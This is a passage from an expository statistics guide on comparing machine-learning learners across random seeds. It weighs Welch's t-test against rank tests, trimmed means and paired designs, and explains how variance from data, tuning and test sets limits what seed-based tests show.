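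This protection has limits. In the exponential row, the Shapiro-Wilk test correctly detects that the data aren't normal, and the rule then picks the weaker test. Lantz, Andersson and Manfredsson (2016), in *Preliminary Tests of Normality When Comparing Three Independent Samples*, found the opposite with exponential data, using the three-group counterparts of Student's test and the Mann-Whitney test. With 30 observations per group and a medium effect, the mean-based test had 56 per cent power, while the rank test and the two-stage procedure both had 85 per cent.

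The two studies created the difference between groups in different ways. Lantz and colleagues shifted whole distributions, which moved their sharp lower edges apart, a difference that rank tests detect easily. Shamsudheen and Hennig stretched one distribution and left its lower edge in place, so much of the difference lay in the size of the largest values, which ranks don't reflect. The normality test detects skew in both cases, so its result doesn't show which test will do better. For error scores over seeds, a shift would mean that one learner is worse under every seed, while a stretch would mean that its bad runs are worse.

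Shamsudheen and Hennig accept much of this. They argue that a useful pre-test would detect only the violations that distort the main test's results. One rule they mention favourably, from Zimmerman, runs both main tests and uses the rank test only if their results differ greatly. They also stress that the researcher must define what "no difference" means once normality is no longer assumed. In their simulations, the correct winner was the same for both main tests. A better pre-test would not solve the problem in the eight-run example, where the correct winner depends on which test is used.

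### Deciding before the scores are in

The simplest alternative is to choose one test in advance based on the question, using a test of means for the difference in expected score or a rank test for the probability of outperforming. The chosen test loses some power if the scores have an unfavourable shape, about 15 percentage points for Welch's test on the t₃ data. Derrick is fairly relaxed about pre-testing but also wants researchers to settle the strategy at the design stage, because the procedure has many versions and they could otherwise pick the one that gives the result they prefer.

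Höfler favours choosing a robust test from the start and warns against running one only as a backup. Running two tests gives two chances of a significant result, and a researcher who calls conflicting results "mixed evidence" may still act as if the effect were real. If a researcher would claim an effect when either test is significant, testing each at 0.025 keeps the combined false positive rate within 5 per cent, provided each test's own rate is at most 2.5 per cent. A researcher who needs to know both whether the means differ and whether one group tends to score higher can report both tests and state which question each one answers.

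Plotting the scores is worthwhile whichever test is used. The Psychonomic Society's *Why you should check–not just test–your statistical assumptions* describes a researcher who gets a Shapiro-Wilk p-value above 0.05 and declares the data normal without drawing a graph. A plot of eight dots would show B's failed run, and the training log might explain it. Höfler points out that plots, unlike tests, don't become stricter as samples grow, but that reading them takes experience and leaves room for wishful choices. A researcher who switches tests after seeing the plot is still following a two-stage procedure, but without a written rule. It is safer to use the plot only to find bugs and count failures, not to choose the test.

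Pilot runs can be used to learn about the shape of the distribution before choosing a test. Rochon and colleagues suggest basing assumptions on earlier studies or pilots. Shamsudheen and Hennig call independent data a valuable option where they exist, but caution that splitting a dataset reduces power and that the two parts may not be truly independent or follow the same model. Fresh seeds largely remove the concern about independence and a shared model, since new runs of the same learner come from the same distribution by construction. Power is still lost, because the pilot runs have to be left out of the final test.

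A pilot can also miss the rare failures that matter most. If one seed in twenty fails, a pilot of 20 runs has a 36 per cent chance of containing no failures. Pilots are more useful for estimating the spread, and therefore how many runs to plan, than for ruling out rare failures.

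## Hundreds or thousands of runs: when a rank test is the better choice

Random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks can train in seconds, so a researcher may have hundreds or thousands of runs of each. Many guides recommend the Mann-Whitney U test for samples this large, mainly because with so many runs a researcher can usually see that the scores are not normally distributed.

### The argument from non-normal scores

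Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Many runs reveal that the scores are not normally distributed.
2. A t-test needs normally distributed scores.
3. A rank test needs no assumptions.
4. A large set of runs therefore calls for a rank test.

Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, warns that Student's t-test is reliable only for normal distributions and calls the Mann-Whitney test "a safer bet". Harris and Tauritz (2023), in *Guide to Statistical Hypothesis Tests for COMP 5660/6660*, usually prefer the rank test because evolutionary algorithms often give very non-normal results "even with large sample sizes", but they require Welch's test in their students' reports. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends rank tests by default for computing experiments, and t-tests mainly for data that have passed a normality check. Coakley and Gundersen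 used 100 seeds per model and still conclude that their non-normal score distributions support using non-parametric methods.

Arcuri and Briand (2011) make the most developed case for a rank test in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*. They write about software engineering, where a program may search at random for an input that makes other software fail. Half of the analyses they reviewed from 2009 relied on a single run. They recommend running each algorithm at least 1,000 times, then using a Mann-Whitney test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) applies their advice unchanged to comparing attack detectors across seeds.

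### Non-normal scores are common, but a t-test can handle many of them

Scores are often non-normal, though many departures from normality are mild. Coakley and Gundersen also cite work by Turan and colleagues, who repeated training 1,000 times for each training-set size on ten datasets and rarely found normal distributions. Those repetitions used new training samples, so the scores reflect more than seed variation.

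A t-test usually doesn't need normal scores when the sample is large, because of the central limit theorem. More runs make skew easier to see, but they also reduce its effect on the test. TSMixer's errors had a skewness of 1.93, so the mean of 100 runs has a skewness of only about 0.19. NLinear's errors had a skewness of 8.36, so the mean of 100 runs still has a skewness of 0.84, and it would take about 10,000 runs to reduce that to 0.08.

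For a learner that occasionally fails, the expected number of failures matters more than the number of runs. If a small fraction q of runs fail and those failures account for most of the spread, the mean of n runs has a skewness of about 1/√(nq), where nq is the expected number of failures. At a failure rate of one in twenty, 1,000 runs include about 50 failures and the skewness is 0.13. At one in a thousand, they include about one failure and the skewness is about 1, roughly the same as for 17 runs at the higher rate.

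Coakley and Gundersen themselves used Welch's t-test to compare the average number of unusually bad runs in 22 sets of image-classification runs with that in 94 sets of forecasting runs, and got a p-value of 0.000016. This doesn't directly contradict their advice, which concerns the models' scores rather than outlier counts, but small whole-number counts are not normally distributed either. Welch's test was a reasonable choice because they wanted to compare averages, and the same reasoning applies to scores.

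### More runs do not repair a rank test

The Mann-Whitney test's p-value assumes that both learners have the same distribution of scores. If their spreads differ but neither tends to outscore the other, adding more runs of both does not bring the test's false positive rate back to 5 per cent. More runs do reduce the error that skewness causes in Welch's test, provided the variance is finite.

Unequal spreads are a reason to choose a corrected rank test, such as Brunner-Munzel, over the Mann-Whitney test, although *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* gives them as a reason to choose Mann-Whitney.

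Switching from a t-test to a Mann-Whitney test also changes the hypothesis being tested. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024), a guide to online experiments, warns against making this switch "mindlessly", because the researcher loses the t-test's information about the size of the difference in means.

### Fagerland's simulations

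Medical researchers moved away from t-tests as their samples became large enough for t-tests to work well. Morten Fagerland's *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* (2012) reports that the share of papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that used t-tests fell from 44 to 26 per cent between 1978–79 and 2004–05, while the share using non-parametric tests rose from 11 to 27 per cent. Over a similar period, the median sample size in the *Lancet* grew from 33 to 3,116.

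To show the consequences, he simulated pairs of gamma or lognormal distributions, both of which have a long tail of high values. The two distributions in a pair had the same mean and the same skewness, which was 1, 2, 3 or 4, but different spreads. He tested eight differences in spread, with one standard deviation between 5 and 50 per cent larger than the other. Each group had 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 observations. He simulated each of the 448 combinations 10,000 times, applying Welch's test and the Mann-Whitney test at the 0.05 level.

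These are the results for gamma distributions with 1,000 observations per group and standard deviations 10 per cent apart. Distribution X has the wider spread.

| Skewness | True P(X<Y) | Mann-Whitney rejections | Welch rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 39.1% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 98.8% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 100% | 4.9% |

Welch's test rejects about 5 per cent of the time, as it should when the means are equal. At a skewness of 3, the Mann-Whitney test rejects almost every time because X is smaller than Y in 56 per cent of comparisons. With 1,000 observations per group, the estimate of that probability has a standard error of about 0.013, so the true value of 0.56 is more than four standard errors from one half. The Brunner-Munzel test, which Fagerland left out, would also reject nearly always, since its null hypothesis is false too.

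A 10 per cent difference in spread has such a large effect because this gamma distribution's values pile up against a lower limit. If X has a wider spread than Y but the same mean, its lower limit is about 0.07 standard deviations below Y's, which puts about 27 per cent of X's values below the lowest value Y can take. Lognormal values don't pile up at the lower edge. For lognormal distributions with the same skewness and difference in spread, P(X<Y) was 0.52 and the Mann-Whitney test rejected in 28 per cent of replications.

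Fagerland describes the medians as equal too, but they can't be exactly equal, because in a skewed distribution the distance between the median and the mean grows with the spread. In the case with 98.8 per cent rejections, the medians are about 0.04 standard deviations apart. This small difference doesn't affect his finding about means.

If X and Y were the errors of two learners, X would be lower than Y in 56 per cent of comparisons between single runs, but X's bad runs would raise its mean to equal Y's.

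Averaged over all 32 combinations of skewness and spread, the rank test's rejection rate climbed steadily with sample size:

| Observations per group | Mann-Whitney, gamma | Welch, gamma | Mann-Whitney, lognormal | Welch, lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 41.6% | 5.0% | 14.4% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 74.7% | 5.0% | 54.3% | 5.0% |

With 1,000 observations per group, the Mann-Whitney p-value was smaller than the t-test p-value in 90 per cent of gamma replications and 82 per cent of lognormal ones. Fagerland suggests that a preference for small p-values may partly explain the popularity of rank tests in large studies. He recommends using t-tests "almost exclusively" for comparing means in such studies.

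His design favoured Welch's test. Because the groups were the same size and equally skewed, much of the skewness cancelled in the difference between their means. He also considered only smooth distributions. The results are good evidence that ordinary skewness does little harm with 1,000 runs, but they don't cover a learner that fails once in a thousand seeds.

### Conditions that favour a rank test

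A rank test is most clearly the better choice when a researcher wants to know P(A>B), the probability that a run of A scores higher than a run of B. This reason applies equally to ten runs and 5,000, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

Arcuri and Briand have a stronger argument than non-normality. They accept that the two tests hardly differ in power and accuracy with 1,000 runs, and would choose between them according to which effect size measure they want. They want one that can be compared across many programs. A difference of 99 test cases on one program can't be compared directly with a difference of 100,000 on another, since the first may be a hundredfold difference and the second only a factor of two. Dividing by the standard deviation would put both on one scale, but they consider this misleading for strongly skewed results. P(A>B) avoids both problems. For two learners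 on one dataset, though, the difference in mean score already has clear units and needs no standardising.

Scores may also have an order but no meaningful distances between them. If human judges grade each trained model's output as poor, fair or good, you can't compute a mean without deciding how much better "good" is than "fair". A rank test uses only the order. With three grades, many scores will be tied, so the software must correct for ties.

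Capped scores raise a similar problem. Suppose the score is the training time a learner needs to reach a target accuracy, and the researcher stops any run that hasn't reached it within ten hours. The researcher knows only that a stopped run would have needed more than ten hours, so the mean time is unknown. A rank test can still use every run by treating the stopped ones as tied for last place.

Arcuri and Briand propose comparing success rates first, with Fisher's exact test, and then, if the rates are similar, comparing the times of successful runs with the Mann-Whitney test. The rates need to be similar because if A succeeds in half its runs and B in 95 per cent, the second test compares A's fastest half with nearly all of B's runs. A cap is not a problem for a t-test if the capped score is itself what matters, such as the computing time spent under a ten-hour limit.

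Failed runs can have an arbitrary or infinite loss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs diverge and the others have an average error of 0.2. If the researcher records each diverged run as an error of 10, the mean is about 0.3. If the program instead stops each diverged run at an error of a million, the mean is about 10,000. P(A>B) is the same in both cases as long as the diverged runs rank last.

When failed runs have a very large loss, Welch's t depends almost entirely on how many runs failed, as in the eight-run example. With 1,000 runs and a stable rival that never fails, t approaches about 1.7 in magnitude for three failures, 2.0 for four and 3.2 for ten. The difference is therefore significant at the 5% level if four or more runs fail, regardless of how the other runs perform.

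Finally, the tails may be so heavy that the mean is unstable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives the example of computing jobs whose sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a tail parameter of 1.5, which has a finite mean but an infinite variance. In a standard queue that serves these jobs in order of arrival, the mean response time is infinite. With scores from such a distribution, the typical error of the sample mean shrinks only as the cube root of the number of runs. A thousand times as many runs make the mean ten times more precise, compared with about 32 times for scores with a finite variance.

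Arcuri and Briand point out that a distribution can lack a finite mean even though every sample from it has one. Their example is the Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each extra toss before the first head, so the expected prize is infinite even though every actual prize is finite. A search that runs until it finds a solution might behave this way. Accuracy, F1 and AUC lie between fixed limits, so the heavy-tail argument doesn't apply to them, but it can apply to squared error, perplexity or time to a target.

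### How many runs a rank test saves

Some researchers prefer rank tests because they can be more powerful. The *relative efficiency* of the rank test is the number of runs the t-test needs divided by the number the rank test needs for the same power. Breheny, in *Relative efficiency*, derives its large-sample value for two distributions that differ only by a shift:

efficiency = 12σ² × (∫ f(x)² dx)²,

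where f is the density of the scores and σ is their standard deviation. The integral is large when most scores lie close together, and σ is large when some lie far away. The rank test therefore gains most when a tight cluster of runs has a few distant stragglers.

| Shape of the scores | Efficiency of the rank test |
|---|---|
| Least favourable shape | 0.864 |
| Normal | 0.955 |
| Uniform | 1 |
| Laplace (a sharp peak with heavier tails) | 1.5 |
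| Exponential | 3 |

In *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests*, Mood calculated that a test comparing medians has an efficiency of 2/π, or 0.64, relative to the t-test for normally distributed scores. In *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test*, Hodges and Lehmann (1956) showed that the rank test's relative efficiency never falls below 0.864 for a shift between continuous distributions. The rank test needs about 16 per cent more runs than the t-test in the worst case and far fewer in good cases.

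This guarantee covers only large samples and pure shifts. Vickers simulated clinical trials with 10 to 800 patients. When the treatment shifted every value, the rank test's efficiency was 0.97 for normal data and 7.1 for an extremely skewed cancer marker. For a moderately skewed headache score, the more powerful test depended on the kind of effect. The rank test's efficiency was 0.93 when the treatment reduced every score by the same amount and 1.14 when it reduced every score by the same percentage.

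Taking logarithms can recover much of the lost power. In the real data for the cancer marker, a regression that adjusted for patients' starting values gave a p-value of 0.216 on the raw scale and 0.0003 on the log scale, while the Mann-Whitney test gave 0.0001. But the log-scale analysis compares mean logarithms rather than the means themselves.

For learners with failed runs, the number of runs needed to detect an improvement depends strongly on the kind of effect. The version of network B that fails under one seed in twenty loses 6.8 points each time. The table gives the approximate number of runs needed of both the original and an improved version for 80 per cent power when the improvement raises mean accuracy by 0.17 points.

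| How the 0.17-point gain arises | Welch's t-test | Mann-Whitney test |
|---|---|---|
| Every run improves by 0.17 points | 1,200 | 40 |
| The failure rate falls from 5% to 2.5% | 930 | 8,400 |

In the first case, the improvement is clear among the successful runs, but the failures add so much variance that it is hard to detect in the mean, so the rank test needs about a thirtieth as many runs as the t-test. In the second case, the improvement doesn't change the scores of successful runs. Most comparisons are between two such runs, so P(A>B) is only 0.5125. The t-test does better because each avoided failure counts for 6.8 points. Comparing the two failure rates would take about 900 runs, roughly as many as the t-test.

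### Trimmed means as a third option

Fagerland notes that outliers don't necessarily invalidate a t-test as a comparison of means, but they can make the mean a poor description of a typical value. He mentions the trimmed mean, and researchers can use the Yuen-Welch test to compare trimmed means.

A 20 per cent trimmed mean drops the lowest fifth and the highest fifth of a learner's scores and averages the rest. Applying the ordinary Welch formula to the remaining scores would understate the uncertainty, because trimming removes the most variable runs. The Yuen-Welch test instead replaces each dropped score with the nearest one kept and calculates the variance s_w² of this adjusted sample. If h of the n scores remain after trimming, the squared standard error of the trimmed mean is

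(n − 1)s_w² / [h(h − 1)].

The test adds these terms for the two learners and then proceeds like Welch's t-test, using h instead of n in the degrees of freedom.

In the eight-run example, 20 per cent trimming drops one run from each end. A's trimmed mean is 84.45 and B's is 85.25. The difference has a standard error of 0.141, which gives t = 5.7 with 10 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.0002. The 95 per cent interval for B's lead is 0.48 to 1.12 points. Unlike a rank test, this method gives an interval for a difference between two averages, in the units of the score, and it allows for unequal spreads.

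The trimmed mean still doesn't estimate the ordinary mean, and more runs don't remove the difference. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the 20 per cent trimmed mean is 0.76. Trimming can also hide frequent failures. If B failed under 19 per cent of seeds, its ordinary mean would drop by 1.3 points, but its trimmed mean would drop by only about 0.1. A trimmed mean is useful for comparing typical runs, but a paper that uses one should also report the failure rate.

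### When almost everything is significant

Two different learners almost never have exactly the same distribution of scores, as Arcuri and Briand observe. With enough runs, a test will detect whatever difference exists. A hundred times as many runs reveal a difference one tenth as large. For normal scores with equal spreads, Welch's test detects these differences 80 per cent of the time:

| Runs of each learner | Difference in standard deviations | Corresponding P(A>B) |
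|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.51 |

In Dong and colleagues' experiment on smells, the two feature sets differed by 0.0002 in mean correlation, about an eighth of the standard deviation across seeds. If that were the true difference, a test with 1,000 seeds per feature set would give a significant result about 80% of the time. The improvement would still be only 0.0002, which hardly anyone would consider worth adding 16 features.

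The p-value also matters less to someone who has to pick a learner. Arcuri and Briand argue that if two algorithms require the same resources, it makes sense to use the one with the better results even when the p-value is above 0.05. If one requires more, the user needs to know whether its advantage is large enough to justify the extra resources.

Judging whether a difference matters requires choosing a margin before the runs, which is the smallest difference worth caring about. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises basing it on something practical, such as a service requirement or an energy budget, rather than a round number. In its example, a lightweight scheduler counts as equivalent to a heavier one if their mean delays differ by less than 2 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is −1.1 to +1.4 per cent, which lies entirely within the margin. With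 thousands of runs, an interval can exclude zero and still lie within the margin, in which case the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

Suppose 1,000 runs each of the boosted trees A and the failure-prone version of network B gave these results:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| B's lead in mean accuracy | 0.51 points | 0.42 to 0.60 |
| Probability that B outperforms A | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
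| Failure rate of B | 5.0% (50 runs) | 3.7% to 6.5% |

Both tests would give very small p-values, which would add almost nothing to the table. B's average lead is clearly large enough if the smallest worthwhile gain is 0.3 points, but if it is 0.5 points, even 1,000 runs are too few to tell. A user who can't tolerate a collapse in one training run out of twenty may choose A even though B leads on both measures.

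The failure rate needs an interval even when no run fails. Zero failures in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, using a one-sided 95 per cent limit. A team that retrains a model every hour would complete 1,000 runs in six weeks, so it could still have several failures a year.

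## What a test over seeds leaves uncertain: data, tuning and dependent runs

With 1,000 runs of each learner, the interval for B's lead in mean accuracy was only 0.42 to 0.60 points. That interval reflects only the variation between seeds on the same training and test data. The lead could still shrink or reverse on new data, and more runs on the same data don't reduce that uncertainty.

### Seed variance and data variance

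Suppose a researcher repeats a whole comparison with a new training set, a new test set and n new seeds for each learner. From one repetition to the next, the gap between the two mean scores has variance

Var(gap) = σ²_data + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/n.

Here σ²_A and σ²_B are the learners' variances across seeds, and σ²_data is the variance of the expected gap from one dataset to another. Only the second term shrinks as n grows, and Welch's squared standard error estimates only that term. The Mann-Whitney U test also omits σ²_data, because all the runs it ranks share one dataset.

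For example, suppose two learners, A and B, are equally accurate over all possible cases, but only A gets 5 per cent of cases right and only B gets another 5 per cent right. A test set of 1,000 cases should contain about 50 of each kind, but it could easily contain 45 of the first and 55 of the second, which puts B ahead by 1 point. Over many such test sets, the gap has a standard deviation of √(0.10/1,000), or 1 point. If both learners have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds, 100 runs of each give a standard error of 0.04 points and a t of about 24. B also wins 99 per cent of comparisons between single runs. Both the t-test and the rank test therefore give tiny p-values, even though A is as likely as B to score higher on a new test set.

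The data term is irrelevant when the test set contains all the data of interest. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving-knowledge test whose questions are public. Most test sets, however, are only samples of the cases that matter.

In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) examined how much repeated training on one split improves a performance estimate. They simulated regression datasets with 100 training cases and trained each learner 20 times, either on one fixed split or on a new random split each time. They measured the error in the average test score, meaning its distance from the trained models' true performance. The third column below shows how many times larger the test set would have to be for a single run to be as precise as 20 runs on one split.

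| Learner | Share of the error variance that depends on the seed | Worth of 20 runs on one split | Reduction in standard deviation from using 20 splits instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression on random features | 65% | 2.3 | 2.0 times |
| Small neural network | 55% | 2.1 | 1.7 times |
| Randomised trees (200 per model) | 1% | 1.0 | 1.9 times |
| Ridge regression | 0% | 1.0 | 1.9 times |

Repeating runs on one split barely helped with the tree model, because its 200 trees had already averaged out the randomness. With the same number of training runs, changing the split helped every learner by a similar factor.

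### How much of the variance comes from the data

Bouthillier and colleagues measured each source of variation separately on five tasks: classifying small photographs, segmenting images, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, such as the initial weights or the order of the training examples, they used 200 seeds and kept everything else fixed. To vary the data, they drew training examples with replacement and tested on examples that were not drawn.

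Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights and the order of the examples each generally caused less than half as much. Half the variance is still about 70 per cent of the standard deviation, so the seed's effect is far from negligible. In the two language tasks, the seed for initial weights affected only the final layer of a pretrained network, so these figures probably understate the effect of training such a network from scratch. Raste and colleagues also found that the data split mattered more than the seed on tabular data.

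Much of the data variance came from the limited size of the test sets. In the three classification tasks, the standard deviation was close to what it would be if each test answer were independently correct with probability equal to the model's average accuracy.

Tuning adds variance too. Bouthillier and colleagues ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three search methods, using up to 200 trials per search. On average, the choice of hyperparameters caused about as much variance as the initial weights. A study that tunes once and then runs 50 seeds doesn't measure the variance from tuning.

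They describe the effect of fixed choices with the formula given earlier for correlated trees in a forest. If each run has variance σ² and any two runs have correlation ρ because they share data or settings, the variance of their mean never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of a thousand runs is no more precise than the mean of two independent ones. In their experiments, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights gave a mean about as precise, at most, as that of two fully independent runs, each with its own data split and its own search for settings. When everything except the settings varied, 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 runs with separate searches.

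### Seed variation as noise from the test set

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, asked whether a run that scores higher is a better model. He trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, with 60,000 seeds at each of four training lengths. After 64 epochs, the mean accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

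He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their lead came almost entirely from the particular images in the first half.

The reason is that the errors on different images are nearly independent across seeds. One image was classified correctly by 36.2 per cent of the networks and another by 60.7 per cent. If the errors were independent, 21.97 per cent should get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. Each image then acts as a separate biased coin toss, and the variance of the test error across seeds is

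(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is now the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the observed 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points across seeds.

Averaging over seeds reduces the variation between runs but not the variation from the choice of test images. Jordan's figures imply that the choice of test images gives one learner's accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.18 points. With 60,000 runs, the standard error due to seeds is 0.0006 points, but the standard deviation due to test images is still 0.18. In a comparison of two learners, some of the variation from test images cancels because many of the same images are hard for both.

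The size of the test set therefore also affects P(A>B). If A's true accuracy were 0.1 points higher than B's and both varied like Jordan's classifier, A would score higher than B in about 68 per cent of comparisons on 10,000 images and about 98 per cent on an unlimited test set.

For problems with two classes, Jordan predicts that the variance of the test error rate across seeds is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test cases. A classifier with 10 per cent errors on 1,000 cases should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The derivation assumes that the share of runs calling a case positive is a good estimate of the probability that it is positive. Among cases that 30 per cent of runs call positive, for example, about 30 per cent should be positive. The prediction closely fitted results on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10. A spread well above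 the prediction suggests that some runs produced worse models.

That happens in several of Jordan's experiments. The table compares the standard deviation on the test set with his estimate of what it would be on unlimited data of the same kind. BERT-Base and BERT-Large are smaller and larger versions of one language model, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases.

| Training | On the test set | On unlimited data |
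|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 points | 0.033 points |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Models really differed in quality when training was short, when fine-tuning was unstable, or when the test data was of a different kind from the training data. The estimated standard deviation between classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

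The three fine-tuning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* also look like an exception, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The study gives the sampling error of its 1,000 test questions as ±3.4 points, or a standard deviation of about 1.7 if that is a 95 per cent interval. One run scored 35.6 on the logic questions, while the others scored 54.0 and 56.2. Test-set noise is unlikely to explain a drop that large, though three runs are too few to show how often it happens.

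### Training noise and evaluation noise

Some models score differently each time someone evaluates them, even with fixed weights. An image generator draws new images, and a game-playing agent may choose its actions at random. More evaluations reduce this noise, but only more training runs reduce the variation from training.

*The FID Lottery* separates variation due to training from variation due to evaluation by using 25 training seeds and evaluating each trained generator ten times. The standard deviation of the image-quality score was 0.438 between generators and 0.137 between evaluations of one generator, a ratio of 3.2. When only one source of training randomness varied, the standard deviation between generators was 0.336 for the random noise in the training loss, 0.294 for the initial weights and 0.221 for the order of the data. With all three fixed, 24 repeated trainings still ended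 with different weights because of hardware effects, but the standard deviation of their scores was 0.047.

The share of variance between seeds that comes from evaluation noise depends on the metric. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained game-playing agents with and without recurrent memory, using 30 seeds for each kind, and evaluated every trained agent three more times on the same 64 maps. For a single evaluation of the final success rate, evaluation noise made up 16 per cent of the variance between seeds with memory and 37 per cent without it. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent with memory had learned the task, the share was 76 per cent, and the verdict changed for eight of the 30 runs on re-evaluation.

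Given these shares, repeating each seed's evaluation saves more seeds for the yes-or-no verdict than for final success. Detecting a 10-point difference in final success would take 11 paired seeds with one evaluation each, or nine with three. For the yes-or-no verdict, three evaluations per seed would reduce the number of seeds needed from 93 to 46.

Wang makes a similar separation for language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, the noise from their varying answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging many answers per question can greatly reduce the total noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging the answers and comparing the two models' scores problem by problem reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging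 a trained model's answers still doesn't show how much they would change if the model were trained again.

### Runs that are not independent

Both Welch's test and the Mann-Whitney U test assume independent runs within each learner. Counting repeated evaluations of one trained model as separate runs is the clearest violation of this assumption. Suppose a researcher trains one generator with each of two identical methods and evaluates each generator ten times. With the standard deviations from *The FID Lottery*, Welch's test would give a significant difference more than 80 per cent of the time, because the two generators differ even though the methods are the same. Averaging the evaluations of each trained model fixes this by giving the test one number per training run.

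Cross-validation creates a less obvious dependence, because repeatedly splitting one dataset into training and test parts puts the same cases in many splits. Eve and colleagues cite a standard approximation in which the scores from two random splits have a correlation equal to the fraction of cases used for testing. With 20 splits and a test fraction of 20 per cent, the mean score has variance 0.24σ², but the usual formula gives about 0.04σ² on average. The standard error is too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. If the gaps between two equally good learners' scores had this correlation, an ordinary t-test on the 20 gaps would wrongly find a difference about 40 per cent of the time.

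To compensate for the correlation, the *corrected resampled t-test* multiplies the variance of the gaps by 1/K + n_test/n_train instead of 1/K, where K is the number of splits and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training parts. In this example, the factor rises from 0.05 to 0.30.

The correction can remove nearly all of the test's power. Eve and colleagues compared three image networks on medical scans at five training sizes and identified 14 real differences using a very large separate test set. With 20 splits of a small dataset, the corrected test had no power to detect nine of them. Its false positive rate averaged below 3 per cent. At the two largest training sizes, averaging over the 20 splits ranked the worst network last every time, but the test's power was at most about 0.3. More splits don't solve this, because they don't change n_test/n_train.

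Ensembles that share members are dependent too. Ten trained networks can form 252 different ensembles of five, which a researcher could easily mistake for 252 independent runs. Two random ensembles share 2.5 members on average, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.5 if every member affects the score equally. By the formula from Bouthillier and colleagues, the 252 ensembles provide only about as much information as two independent ones, which is also how many ten networks can form without sharing members.

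### When shared splits call for a paired test

If every run of both learners uses the same fixed split, the split gives no basis for pairing the runs, so Welch's test or the Mann-Whitney U test is appropriate. If the split changes from run to run but both learners are run on each split, their scores are paired, and the test should use the difference within each pair.

Pairing scores by dataset can make a difference between learners much easier to detect. Suppose learner B scores 0.5 points higher than learner A on average, the choice of dataset shifts both scores together with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each learner has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds. With ten independent datasets, Welch's test would typically give t = 0.55. A paired t-test removes the shared shifts and would typically give t = 3.7, with a p-value of about 0.005.

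Eve and colleagues use a paired t-test for this reason. Each of their 50 seeds draws a new dataset from a large pool as well as new splits and new random numbers for training, so "seed" means more there than a change of random numbers on fixed data. Both learners use the same splits. For each seed s, they calculate the difference D_s between the learners' scores, averaged over the splits, and then

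t = D̄ / (s_D/√50),

where D̄ is the mean of the 50 differences and s_D is their standard deviation. The test has 49 degrees of freedom.

One comparison used BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, another language network, both fine-tuned on 3,000 restaurant and shop reviews. BERT led by 0.56 points on average and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, so t was 2.15 and the p-value 0.037. Yet with a single split, BERT scored higher for only 24 per cent of the seeds. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in most single comparisons but occasionally failed badly, which lowered its mean. Even with paired runs, researchers still have to choose between testing the difference in expected score and testing the probability that one model outperforms the other. The sign test is the paired test for that probability.

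Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, saying it doesn't hurt even if the shared seeds have no common effect. That is nearly true with 30 runs. But with three runs of each learner, the paired test has two degrees of freedom and needs a t of 4.30 for significance, while an unpaired test can have four and then needs only 2.78. With very few runs, pairing by seed number alone is a poor idea unless the seed also controls something that affects both learners alike.

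### Crossed designs

A mean score per run doesn't show which test cases the model got right. If the researcher saves the result for every case, a single analysis can include variation across both seeds and cases. The design is *crossed* when the researcher tests every trained model on every case.

Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, treats the learner in such analyses as a fixed factor, because the researcher wants to compare these particular learners. Seeds, test cases and training sets are random factors, because the researcher wants conclusions that hold for new ones.

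Reveron-Fonseca uses this model for one kind of agent:

y = μ + seed effect + map effect + (seed × map) effect + evaluation noise.

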